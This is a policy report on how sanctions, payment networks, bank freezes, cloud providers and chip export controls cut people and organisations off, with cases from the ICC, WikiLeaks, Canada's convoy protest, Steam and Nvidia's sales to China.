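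US law forbids American people and companies to give funds, goods or services to a sanctioned person, or to accept any from them. Americans must also freeze any of that person's property they hold, and the ban covers payments that only pass through the United States. Americans who break it risk up to 20 years in prison, according to Justice Initiative's *Kimberly Prost et al. v. Donald J. Trump et al*, a case page from lawyers for one of the sanctioned judges. Amazon, Airbnb, PayPal and Expedia therefore had no real choice but to comply. The delivery firm UPS can block an online order from a European shop for the same reason.

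Losing access to Visa and Mastercard does the most damage. Even if Guillou's bank is French and the shop is Dutch, an American network must refuse any payment request sent over it. France's domestic card system avoids this problem in French shops, but it is little use in The Hague, where the court sits.

US law does not prohibit a French bank from moving euros between European accounts, as long as no American person or company takes part. Some European banks refuse anyway. Guillou said colleagues had seen transfers and purchases fail because the recipient's bank rejected a payment from a sanctioned person.

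| What failed | Who refused | Did US law require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Visa, Mastercard | Yes |
| Accounts and bookings | Amazon, Airbnb, PayPal, Expedia | Yes |
| Some euro transfers | European banks | No |
| Albanese's account in Italy | Banca Etica, an Italian bank | No |

Albanese described similar difficulties at a hearing in the Italian Senate. The manager of Banca Etica regretted having to close her account and asked politicians to take countermeasures.

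These refusals by European banks are over-compliance. The banks fear for their American business, with some reason, because the order allows the US government to sanction foreigners who support a sanctioned person.

Guillou, who is 50, said he could cope because he remembered living without the internet. He thought the same sanctions would be "a true civil death" for a 25-year-old whose whole life is online.

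The sanctions have not visibly changed the court's rulings. Nine of its officials were already under sanctions when its appeal judges ruled against Israel in December 2025. The sanctions have a more visible effect on people who help the court, since American lawyers and academics who assist a sanctioned prosecutor risk criminal charges.

### The prosecutor's email

In May 2025 the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. He had also lost his bank cards, and banks had blocked his accounts in Britain.

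Microsoft disputed the wider conclusion that many Europeans drew, stating in June 2025 that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. It acknowledged that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection.

The two versions conflict less than the headlines suggested, because Khan lost his Microsoft account while the court kept its contract. Microsoft's wording doesn't make clear whether the company or the court's own administrators cut him off. Either way, the cause was the risk of prosecution Microsoft would have faced if it had continued to serve him.

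In September 2025 Reuters reported that the court had paid its staff in advance for the rest of the year and was looking for other banking providers. Paying early protects salaries for a few months, but the court still needs a bank. That autumn the court confirmed plans to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. The change was evidently incomplete in December, when Ambos, writing in Verfassungsblog, was still urging the court to become independent of American companies.

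### The listing of the court itself

On October 9, 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced sanctions on the whole International Criminal Court, calling it a "rogue court" and speaking of "crippling its ability to operate against us" (Quell, 2026, *Trump administration imposes sweeping sanctions on International Criminal Court*). The sanctions cut the court off from the dollar and from American financial services and technology companies. American companies and individuals have six months to end their dealings with it.

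The ICC called the step unprecedented, noted that the United States had already sanctioned thirteen of its judges and prosecutors, and asked its member states for concrete help. Canada, Japan, Britain and five EU countries jointly declared that they strongly disagreed with the sanctions.

Sanctions on individuals had mostly disrupted their private lives, but sanctioning the whole court threatens its contracts, its payroll and its members' contributions. It also affects investigations the United States has supported, including those in Sudan, Libya and Ukraine.

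### The judges go to court in New York

Three of the sanctioned judges, Kimberly Prost of Canada, Solomy Balungi Bossa of Uganda and Reine Alapini-Gansou of Benin, sued Trump and his administration in Manhattan in June 2026. Earlier lawsuits had challenged the order, but Justice Initiative, which represents Prost, says this is the first brought by ICC judges.

They argue first that Trump exceeded his powers. The court has claimed jurisdiction over crimes on its members' territory since 2002, so they see nothing unusual or extraordinary in that claim, and no emergency. They add that Congress has already decided how a president may respond. The American Service-Members' Protection Act lets him provide legal help to accused Americans, submit evidence in their favour and argue before the court. It allows "all means necessary" only for freeing people the court is holding, and does not list sanctions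 among the permitted responses.

The sanctions froze the American bank accounts of two of the judges. They argue that the government took their property without notice, a hearing or compensation, in breach of the Fifth Amendment. All three judges also call their listing arbitrary because the government presented no specific evidence.

In July the government asked the court to dismiss the case. In November 2026 Judge Jesse Furman refused to suspend the sanctions while the case continued.

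Furman had twice ruled against the same order. In July 2025 he protected two law professors who wanted to keep assisting the ICC, holding that the order restricted their speech because of its content. In his *Opinion and Order*, Furman (2025) compared the order with the 2020 one and wrote, "In law, as in life, two wrongs do not make a right." The ruling applied only to those two plaintiffs and left the order standing, according to Just Security. In autumn 2026 he also barred sanctions on two American human rights organisations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge bars sanctions on human rights orgs for working with ICC*.

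These successes were based on the free speech rights of Americans who help the court. The three judges are foreigners, and their complaint is based on other grounds.

Albanese's case shows that a court victory can bring only brief relief from sanctions. UN policy barred her from suing, so her husband and her daughter, who is an American citizen, sued in her place. On May 13, 2026, Judge Richard Leon ordered the government to remove her from the sanctions list, finding that she had "done nothing more than speak". An appeals court put his order on hold nine days later, and by May 28 the government had put her back on the list.

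### The EU blocking statute

The EU adopted its blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, in 1996 to protect European companies from American measures against Cuba, Iran and Libya. It forbids people and companies in the EU to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex. European courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on those laws, and anyone who suffers a loss because of them can sue for damages. A company that would suffer serious harm by disobeying a listed law can ask the European Commission for permission to obey it.

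The annex to the EU's blocking statute does not include Executive Order 14203, so a bank in Paris can close a judge's account because of the American sanctions without breaking the statute. Activating the statute against these sanctions would mean adding the order to the annex.

The statute has a poor record. It did not stop SWIFT from suspending Iranian banks in 2018, and a case from the same year showed its limits. Deutsche Telekom had cancelled the phone and internet contracts of Iran's Bank Melli, and the bank sued in Germany. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a company may end a contract without giving reasons, but not because of the sanctions the statute lists. If the evidence suggests that sanctions were the motive, the company has to prove otherwise.

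The ruling favoured the bank up to this point, but the judges added that a court should not revive the contract if this would harm the company disproportionately, taking into account how likely and how large its losses would be. Companies with a large American business, which are the most likely to over-comply, can therefore make the strongest case for this exception.

The penalties are lopsided too. German law caps the fine for breaking the statute at €500,000. The French bank BNP Paribas paid the United States almost $9 billion in 2014 for handling payments linked to Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

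The statute has worked better as a bargaining tool. In the late 1990s, after the EU adopted it and complained to the World Trade Organization, Washington agreed to keep suspending a law that let Americans sue European companies over confiscated property in Cuba. Trump ended the suspension in 2019.

Supporters of using the statute now include UN experts and Ambos. ASU Law's *Trump Administration ICC Sanctions Face Setbacks* describes the experts' appeal, and Ambos thinks the statute would help willing companies keep their contracts. A bank manager reluctant to close an account could tell American officials that European law required him to keep it open. *The Clock Is Ticking* (Reboul, 2026) urges the Commission to act before the American licence for winding down business expires.

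Ambos suspected in 2025 that the EU was holding back from using its blocking statute partly for fear that Washington would respond by sanctioning the whole court. Washington has now done so anyway, and that objection has lost its force. But the statute would still expose European companies to punishment under EU law for complying with the sanctions and under US law for defying them, and it would do nothing about a refusal by Visa in the United States. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, has called it the "nuclear option", and the Commission still hopes for a diplomatic settlement.

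On December 4, 2026, the EU's justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, again gave no clear answer on whether the EU would use its Blocking Statute to protect the court, according to Anadolu's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor*. He pointed to a recent Commission notice about EU companies continuing to serve the court. One of the American licences expires on April 7, 2027. When the Commission last extended the statute's annex, in 2018, the change took two months to come into force because the European Parliament and the member states had time to object. On that timetable, the Commission would have to act by early February for a new extension to take effect before the licence expires, unless Parliament and the member states agreed in advance not to object.

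### A central bank account, Wero and the digital euro

Amnesty International and the International Federation for Human Rights want the court to move its money away from commercial banks that are nervous about US sanctions. Their joint appeal, Amnesty's *EU* (2026), calls on the court to apply for an account at the European Central Bank (ECB). They cite Article 23 of the ECB's statute, which covers dealings with international organisations, and note that euro-area central banks have kept serving entities under US sanctions before.

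A central bank has no American customers to lose, and the United States would disrupt its own financial system by sanctioning the ECB. The court could use an account there to receive members' contributions and pay salaries. But a commercial bank could still refuse to accept a sanctioned judge's salary, which is the problem Guillou's colleagues faced. The two groups therefore also propose a coalition of publicly owned banks with little American business, which would serve the judges, the staff and sanctioned organisations.

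European payment services would solve a different part of the problem. Wero, which a group of European banks launched in 2024, lets people pay by phone from one bank account to another. Its owners have also bought iDEAL, the service that most Dutch online shoppers use. Neither needs Visa or Mastercard, so the American sanctions that bar those networks from serving the judges would not stop a payment. The bank on either side could still refuse it, and a judge whose bank had closed his account could not use Wero.

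Guillou has called for a digital euro, the public currency that Cipollone also proposed. The ECB would issue it and run the system behind it, but banks would handle most customers' accounts. It would protect a sanctioned judge only if the law obliged those banks to serve him. The ECB said in 2025 that if the EU passed the necessary law in 2026, it could issue the first digital euros in 2029, about two years after the court's American licence expires.

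## Payment cut-offs at home: WikiLeaks, Canada's convoy protest and Steam

The judges in The Hague lost their cards because a government had put them on a public sanctions list, and they could at least sue over the listing. Payment companies have also cut people off without sanctions. American officials pressed the companies that carried WikiLeaks' donations but never issued an order. Canada's cabinet issued banks an emergency order that lasted eight days. The pressure over Steam, a shop for computer games, came from a small campaign group in Australia.

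### WikiLeaks, 2010

WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, began releasing about 250,000 American diplomatic cables in late November 2010. Within three weeks PayPal, Mastercard, Visa, Western Union and Bank of America had stopped handling donations to it. No court had ruled against WikiLeaks, and in January 2011 the US Treasury declined a congressman's request to put it on the sanctions list.

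The companies gave different grounds. PayPal froze the account on December 4, and its vice-president Osama Bedier told a conference in Paris that the State Department had called the activity illegal, The Hindu reported. PayPal soon clarified that officials had not instructed it to act and that it had relied on a letter the State Department had sent to WikiLeaks. Mastercard cited a rule against "directly or indirectly engaging in or facilitating any action that is illegal", according to Emirates 24/7. Bank of America cited its internal policies rather than the law, saying that WikiLeaks "may be engaged" in activities inconsistent with them, according to The Charlotte Observer (2010). The Swiss post office's bank closed the account of WikiLeaks' founder, Julian Assange, because he had given it false information, an ordinary know-your-customer reason.

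The suspicion of illegality had some basis. The United States charged Assange in 2018, and in 2024 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to obtain and disclose national defence information. But *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* published many of the same cables, and their readers could still pay for subscriptions by card.

In October 2011 Assange said that the blockade had destroyed 95% of WikiLeaks' revenue and that the site would suspend publishing. WikiLeaks needed $3.5 million for the next 12 months, according to Bank Systems & Technology's *Wikileaks Claims Bank Blockade*. It had lived on its reserves for 11 months, according to Computerwoche's *WikiLeaks suspends publication because of financial boycott*. The 95% is WikiLeaks' own figure, and donations would probably have fallen somewhat anyway once the cables were no longer front-page news. The site was publishing again by December.

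Supporters could still send bank transfers or cash by post, and from June 2011 they could send Bitcoin. In 2012 a group of American journalists and activists set up the Freedom of the Press Foundation, which accepts card donations and passes them on to WikiLeaks, as it explains in *Beat the Financial Blockade*. Card networks process these donations as payments to the foundation, so blocking them would have meant blocking an American charity that also raised money for other news organisations.

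### The Icelandic ruling

WikiLeaks got its card payments back through a contract dispute. DataCell, an Icelandic hosting company that collected its donations, signed an agreement in June 2011 with Valitor, the local partner of Visa and Mastercard. Finextra's *Icelandic court orders Valitor to process WikiLeaks donations* reports that Valitor tested and opened the payment gateway, then promptly closed it. Valitor said in its defence that DataCell had not told it the payments would include donations to WikiLeaks, International Business Times' *WikiLeaks loses Icelandic financial lifeline* reported at the time.

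A Reykjavik court found in July 2012 that Valitor had broken the contract, and Iceland's Supreme Court upheld the ruling on April 24, 2013. According to The Green Sheet, a trade publication, it found that Valitor had known the gateway's purpose when it signed and had shown no evidence that accepting the donations was illegal. American Banker's *Iceland’s Top Court Orders Valitor to Process WikiLeaks Payments* reported that Valitor had 15 days to reopen the gateway or pay 800,000 kronur ($6,800) a day. Valitor complied, and card donations resumed. In 2019 a Reykjavik court awarded DataCell and WikiLeaks' publishing company damages of about 1.2 billion kronur, roughly $10 million.

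PayPal took a few days to cut WikiLeaks off, while the legal remedy took well over two years and required an existing contract. DataCell could sue Valitor because Valitor had agreed to process its payments. A publisher that every processor had turned away would have had no contract to enforce. The ruling also did not stop Visa and Mastercard from refusing payments elsewhere. DataCell complained about them to the European Commission, and in November 2012 the European Parliament asked the Commission to stop card companies from refusing businesses and campaign groups. The Commission let the blocking continue, according to EDRi's *Iceland’s Supreme Court lifted the financial blocking of Wikileaks*.

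### Canada's emergency order, 2022

In late January 2022, a convoy of truckers and their supporters filled the centre of Ottawa to protest against vaccine rules and other pandemic restrictions, and stayed for about three weeks. Other protesters blocked border crossings. On February 14, the government invoked the Emergencies Act for the first time since Parliament passed it in 1988.

The next day the cabinet made the *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (2022). Banks, credit unions, insurers, crowdfunding platforms and payment companies had to stop all dealings with any "designated person", which meant anyone who was directly or indirectly taking part in a banned assembly, travelling to one or giving property to support one. Each institution had to check continuously whether it had such customers, freeze their money, and report their property and transactions to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police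 (RCMP) or the intelligence service. No judge took part at any stage, and nobody could sue a bank for complying.

In practice the police supplied most of the names. According to the Federal Court of Appeal's *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026), the RCMP gave financial institutions information on about 57 people and organisations, and the institutions froze about 257 accounts. Isabelle Jacques of Canada's finance department told legislators the count was about 280, including credit cards and lines of credit (openparliament.ca). The total frozen was about C$8 million, of which one payment company held C$3.8 million.

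The RCMP's *Statement on the freezing of financial accounts* (2022) described the people on its list as influencers in the Ottawa protest and vehicle owners or drivers who would not leave. The RCMP said it had never given the banks a list of donors. In *Enforcement under the Emergencies Act* (2022), it said the banks had to decide which accounts to freeze. The banks had little idea how to find anyone the police had not named, and the RCMP advised them to "leverage the news" and look at social media.

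There seems to have been little over-compliance, although these conditions favored it. Michael Hatch of the Canadian Credit Union Association told legislators that the accounts credit unions had frozen beyond the police list could be counted "on one hand", as openparliament.ca records. Unlike banks that fear American sanctions, the Canadian banks faced no threat to their access to the dollar. The order also protected them from lawsuits only for complying with it, so they could arguably be sued for freezing the wrong customer's money.

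People on the list had no warning. Edward Cornell, a 64-year-old military veteran who had joined the convoy, lost the use of his bank account and credit cards and could not pay his bills, according to *Challenging the Government of Canada's invocation of the Emergencies Act* by the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, the legal group behind his case. A spouse who shared an account with a protester lost access too. The government later defended this by arguing that protesters could otherwise have drawn on the joint account.

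The banks unfroze the accounts almost as quickly as they had frozen them. On February 21 the RCMP began telling banks that it no longer believed the people it had named were taking part. The government revoked the emergency on February 23, and by the following day the banks had unfrozen every account.

The RCMP said it had used the order to "strongly encourage" people to leave, and the protest did fade during those days. But between February 17 and 21 police also arrested 196 people in Ottawa and towed or removed 115 vehicles, so nobody can say how much of the effect came from the banks. Police had cleared the busiest border crossing, the Ambassador Bridge, on February 13, before the order. Canada also had slower ways to reach the money. On February 10 Ontario's attorney general had persuaded a judge to freeze donations that the convoy had raised on GiveSendGo, an American crowdfunding site,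 though the company replied that Canada had no authority over it.

### What the Canadian courts decided

The Emergencies Act requires a public inquiry after any use of it, and in February 2023 the inquiry concluded that the government had met the legal threshold. In January 2024 Judge Richard Mosley of the Federal Court disagreed, finding that there had been no national emergency. *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal* (Bronskill, 2026) reports that three appeal judges unanimously upheld his ruling in January 2026, writing that the protests "fell well short of a threat to national security".

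The two courts differed over the bank accounts. Section 8 of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people against unreasonable search and seizure. The government argued that it had frozen the money without taking it, but Mosley replied that most people would consider an account seized if its owner could not use it, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Federal Court found decision to declare emergency fell short of Emergencies Act requirements*. JURIST's *Federal court judge rules government lacked authority to invoke Emergencies Act* (2024) reported that he also found the seizures unreasonable because the banks had no objective standard to apply.

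The appeal judges held that freezing an account was not a seizure, because section 8 protects privacy and a bank that blocks an account reveals nothing about its owner. But they objected that banks had to send customers' financial details to the police without a warrant, on mere "reason to believe" that the customer was involved. Customers had no way to challenge the disclosure, and the police could use the details to prosecute protesters. The judges called the idea that banks might identify suspects from the news and social media "troubling in the extreme". They suggested that the cabinet could have barred the police from using the records in prosecutions, given banks a reliable source of names, or let customers ask for a review.

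In Farrell and Newman's terms, the court ruled against the panopticon effect, the power to watch. Its objection to the chokepoint was narrower. It found the freeze unlawful because the declaration of emergency behind it was unlawful, so a government that could prove a real emergency might freeze accounts in the same way again. The court declined to rule on whether the freeze breached Canada's older Bill of Rights, which protects property against loss without due process, because the two men in the case whose accounts had been frozen had not relied on it.

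The government has appealed. In its *Memorandum of Argument* (2026), it asks the Supreme Court to settle how judges should review an emergency that a cabinet declares in a fast-moving crisis. The court agreed on October 22, 2026 to hear the case, and according to the schedule on its docket, the parties will file documents until May 2027. The courts will have taken more than five years to decide whether a freeze that lasted days was legal. By 2024, Cornell and his fellow applicant Vincent Gircys had won their legal costs and a declaration that their rights had been infringed, according to Mosley's formal order in *Jost v Governor in Council*.

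### Steam and Itch.io, 2025

Steam, owned by the American company Valve, is the largest shop for PC games. Itch.io is a much smaller one, popular with independent developers. Both sold sexually explicit games. In April 2025, after complaints, the developers of *No Mercy*, a game about rape and incest, withdrew it from Steam.

Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against pornography, said it had found hundreds of similar games. Believing that Steam was ignoring it, the group published an open letter to PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and other payment companies on July 11, alongside an email campaign. According to The Independent, it wanted them to suspend payments to both shops until things changed, but did not make clear whether it objected only to games that endorsed sexual violence or to any that featured it. 404 Media's *The Anti-Porn Crusade That Censored Steam and Itch.io Started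 30 Years Ago* found that the group's figure was based on tags that users had attached to the games. The letter's other signatories did not answer when 404 Media asked whether they had checked the figure.

Valve gave way in five days. On July 16 it added a rule against content that might break the standards of its payment processors, card networks and banks, and it removed many adult games within a day. 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games* quotes Valve's explanation that losing payment methods "would prevent customers from being able to purchase other titles". A processor can have this power even if it objects to only a few of a shop's goods. If adult games bring in 1% of a shop's sales and a processor handles half of its payments, the shop will drop the games to keep the processor, even if they are all legal.

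Itch.io hid all adult works from search on July 23, according to QBurgh's *Thousands of games have been censored from major platforms*. With a small team and a huge catalogue, it hid the works before reviewing them. Robert Yang, whose work includes *Radiator 2*, learned from social media that Itch.io had hidden the game. GamesRadar+'s *Game industry fires back as certain adult games continue to be delisted* reported the International Game Developers Association's complaint that the removals disproportionately harmed developers of legal, consensual content, including those from marginalised communities.

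The companies then gave different accounts of who had decided. Mastercard said on August 1 that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had refused to speak to it directly and had instead spoken to processors and their banks, which rejected Valve's policy of selling whatever was legal. They cited Mastercard's rule 5.12.7, which forbids transactions that are illegal or that, in Mastercard's sole discretion, may damage its goodwill. Itch.io said that its processor, Stripe, blamed its banking partners.

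These accounts can all be true. Mastercard holds each bank responsible for the shops that take payments through it, so a bank applying rule 5.12.7 has to guess what might damage Mastercard's reputation, and Mastercard penalizes it for guessing wrong. The bank will guess cautiously, even if Mastercard never looks at a game. Still, Mastercard's claim to allow all lawful purchases is hard to reconcile with a rule that lists damage to its reputation as a ground for prohibiting a transaction, separate from illegality.

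Collective Shout's letter may also have had less influence than it was credited with. Valve later disclosed that PayPal's bank had stopped processing Steam payments in some currencies in early July, before the letter or within days of it, though the group had already been campaigning for weeks.

At the end of July, Itch.io began restoring free adult works to its search pages, because they needed no payment processor. It suspended Stripe payments for adult content and looked for other processors. In August, Steam customers could use PayPal in only six major currencies, and Valve kept its new rule. Developers could not appeal a removal to the bank or card network behind it, because their only contract was with the store.

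### Pressure from officials without an order

The First Amendment bars the American government from suppressing lawful speech, but it does not bind Mastercard or Collective Shout. Courts therefore have to distinguish a company's own choice from one that an official forced on it. WikiLeaks was a hard case because officials had publicly condemned the site but, as far as anyone has shown, had not threatened the payment companies.

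Operation Choke Point, which the US Justice Department began in 2013, was more direct. It targeted fraudulent merchants, some of them payday lenders, who were taking money from people's accounts. Investigators reasoned that they could stop many merchants at once by going after the banks that processed the withdrawals, and they sent subpoenas to more than 50 banks and payment companies. In the first settlement, in January 2014, Four Oaks Bank of North Carolina paid $1.2 million over claims that it had ignored clear signs of fraud by merchants who used its access to the payment system.

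In 2011 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many banks, published a list of merchants associated with high-risk activity. It included both fraudulent schemes and lawful businesses such as gun dealers, tobacco sellers and pornographers. Banks that read the list while the subpoenas were going out had reason to think that regulators wanted them to drop such customers. The FDIC withdrew the list in July 2014, and the Justice Department ended the operation in 2017.

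How much it harmed lawful businesses is disputed. House Republicans concluded in 2014 that the department had set out to choke off legal industries. The FDIC's inspector general found in 2015 that the agency had played an inconsequential part in the operation, but that the list had created a perception that the FDIC discouraged banks from serving those merchants. That perception was enough to deter nervous banks.

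A case from Illinois is closer to what happened with Steam. In 2015 Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, wrote to Visa and Mastercard demanding that they stop serving Backpage, a classified-advertising site that carried sex ads. Both companies did so within days. A federal appeals court ordered Dart to stop because, although he had no authority over either company, he had used his office to imply legal consequences. The court could not make the card companies resume service if they chose not to.

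The Supreme Court confirmed the principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo was New York's chief financial regulator when a gunman killed 17 people at a Florida school in February 2018. According to the National Rifle Association, she told executives of the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated breaches if it stopped insuring gun groups. She also wrote to banks and insurers, urging them to consider the reputational risk of dealing with the NRA. Several insurers, which had been selling the NRA unlawful policies, paid fines and agreed to stop.

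All nine justices held that the NRA had a valid claim if its allegations were true. An official may criticise a group, urge companies to drop it and punish real breaches of insurance law, but may not threaten punishment to suppress the group's views. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts look at the official's wording and tone, whether she has power over the company, whether the company took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences. The justices treated no single factor as decisive.

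The NRA gained little from its Supreme Court victory. In July 2025 the appeals court held that Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. The Supreme Court's ruling still serves as a warning to future officials, but a target must first learn what an official privately told its bank, and the bank has good reason to keep quiet.

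### Why payment companies refuse customers

Payment companies often refuse businesses simply to protect themselves from losses. If a shop takes orders, ships nothing and goes bankrupt, its customers reclaim their money and the shop's bank has to cover the loss. Banks therefore charge some types of business more and decline others, including lawful ones with many disputed charges. Adult content is one example, because people caught paying for it sometimes deny the purchase.

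Cutting off payments has also stopped serious harm. In December 2020 *The New York Times* reported that the video site Pornhub was hosting recordings of child abuse and rape. Mastercard and Visa cut the site off within a week, and it removed all videos from unverified users, about ten million of them. Years of complaints from victims had not achieved that. The following year Mastercard began requiring adult sites to document the consent of everyone shown. Payment companies can also face legal risk if they keep serving such a site. In 2022 a federal judge in California let a woman whose abuse appeared on Pornhub pursue a claim against Visa for continuing to process payments for the site's owner.

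Payment companies can also argue that they are private firms, and that without a right to refuse customers they would have to work for people they find repellent. This argument works well for a small bank with many competitors, but it is weaker for Visa and Mastercard, since a shop that loses either of them loses a large share of its customers. Many countries forbid railways and telephone companies to turn away lawful customers for the same reason. But a duty on payment companies to serve everyone would need an exception for fraud and crime, and the companies would still have to decide who fell under it, usually before a court had ruled.

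The law also limits the duty to explain a refusal. An American bank that reports a customer's transactions to the government as suspicious is not allowed to tell the customer. If it then closes the account, the customer gets a vague letter, whether the bank suspected money laundering or disliked the customer's politics.

### The fair banking order of August 2025

President Trump has long complained that large banks turned him away after he left office in 2021. The banks deny doing so for political reasons. On August 7, 2025, he signed an executive order, Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans, against "debanking", its supporters' term for refusing or closing accounts because of a customer's politics, religion or lawful line of business. The order's preamble cites Operation Choke Point.

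The order required bank regulators to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance within 180 days. Examiners had used the term for the danger that a bank's customers would bring it bad publicity, and Vullo's letters had relied on the same idea. Regulators also had 120 days to look for banks that had debanked customers and to penalise them where the law allowed. The Small Business Administration had to get its lenders to find and reinstate customers they had wrongly dropped.

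In October 2025 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed a rule to put the first part into effect. The rule would bar examiners from marking a bank down over reputation risk, or pressing it to close an account because of the customer's views or lawful but unpopular business. In December the Comptroller's office published preliminary findings that the nine largest national banks had, between 2020 and 2023, restricted industries such as oil, guns, tobacco, adult entertainment and crypto, or made them pass extra reviews. An extra review is much milder than a closed account, and the findings do not establish how many customers lost accounts.

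The proposed rule addresses the weakness that Choke Point exposed, because it would bar examiners from mentioning reputation and so from hinting at it. The search for past offenders uses the same fear of regulators to make banks keep customers, and leaves the administration to decide which refusals were political. The order does not cover refusals required by sanctions, which were closing the accounts of judges at the International Criminal Court under the same president. It also does not cover banks that keep a customer but turn away the customer's AI agent, as American banks began to do in 2026.

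A rule for bank examiners does not change the card networks' contracts. Mastercard's rule 5.12.7 protects the company's own reputation, and Mastercard can enforce it against any bank that wants to accept its cards. A game shop could therefore find a bank willing to serve it and still lose its card payments.

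## Cutting off chips, cloud services and AI models

Losing rented computing affects a company immediately, as losing card payments affects a shop. A company that owns its chips can keep using them after a cutoff, because an Nvidia processor in its own building needs only electricity, cooling and the software already on it.

Cloud customers use the service through an account that the provider can disable. When a customer's staff open a mailbox or its programs read a file, the provider's servers check the account and issue a temporary pass. Microsoft's passes last 60 to 90 minutes by default, so a customer whose account it disables usually loses access to everything within about an hour and a half. That includes the customer's own files, because they are stored on the provider's disks. Providers can cut off AI models that customers use over the internet in the same way, because the models never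 leave the providers' machines.

### Export controls on chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of advanced chips under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, but BIS claims authority over advanced chips anywhere if their makers used American software or equipment. A Malaysian reseller therefore needs an American licence to send such a chip to Shanghai.

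BIS has changed its chip export rules for China several times, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed weaker chips to comply. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) traces the earlier versions of the rules.

| Date | US decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS bars the A100 and H100 | Nvidia sells China the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | BIS tightens the limits | Nvidia replaces them with the much weaker H20 |
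| April 2025 | BIS requires a licence for the H20 | Sales stop |
| July 2025 | Washington agrees to license the H20 | Beijing discourages purchases |
| January 2026 | BIS considers H200 sales case by case | Few chips arrive before August |

The H20 ban lasted about three months. In August 2025 Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from licensed sales to China. The arrangement was legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 law forbids fees for processing licence applications. Later that month, Nvidia said the government had not published a regulation to put the arrangement into effect.

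In December 2025 President Trump offered China the H200, which scores about six times higher than the H20 on the government's measure of processing performance. This time Washington took its share as a 25% tariff. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the chips had to enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, which let the government charge the tariff on them as imports. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. If customs valued them at their sale price, the tariff brought in about $600 million.

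A control is a weaker threat when the government relaxes it for a payment, because the buyer can reasonably expect to bargain. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler pressed his staff to speed up the approvals.

### Smuggling

BIS controls the sale of a chip but cannot see where it ends up. Smugglers typically have a company in Malaysia or Singapore order servers for a data centre there, then send them on to China. On October 1, 2026, American police arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. Prosecutors allege that more than $300 million worth of servers reached China with false paperwork about who would use them. *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes using 5G networks to check where chips are, notes that investigators pieced together such cases from shipping and payment records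 months or years later.

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the chips smuggled through 2025 had the combined computing power of 660,000 H100 chips, which would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

Epoch AI, a research group, reached its figure in two ways. It added up the smuggling that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and for cases nobody had found. Separately, it estimated how many dealers in China were selling smuggled chips and how many each sold. The median estimates were about 530,000 and 700,000, respectively.

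This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the dealer estimate borrows heavily from the CNAS model and some of the same chips probably appear in both. The result also depends on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI could only place between 10% and 80%. Epoch AI's 90% range for the total is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade statistics offer a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

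Tighter rules also encouraged smuggling. The *Financial Times* found that more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips entered China illegally during the three-month H20 ban.

### How far the controls slowed Chinese AI

Chips already in China keep working, so the controls do their damage gradually. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, write that the cost of building the most advanced models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. If a Chinese company owns just enough chips to train a leading model today and can buy no more, in two years its chips would cover only between a twelfth and a quarter of the cost of a leading model. Better methods would let it train a stronger model on the same chips, but its rivals would have those methods and more chips.

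Chinese companies have also been able to buy smuggled chips and Chinese ones. Huawei, the main Chinese maker, aimed to make 400,000 Ascend processors in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* judged that year that this was too few for training frontier models, because many developers shared the supply and the chips often had defects. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had postponed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips.

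DeepSeek's success, often cited as proof that the controls failed, shows that the first version of the rules was loose but reveals little about what the later ones did. R1, the model that made the company famous in January 2025, was built on V3, which DeepSeek had trained on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia could legally sell those chips to China until October 2023.

A more recent test suggests the gap remains but is narrowing. In July 2026 British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the best American models. The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have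 got the same results from them.

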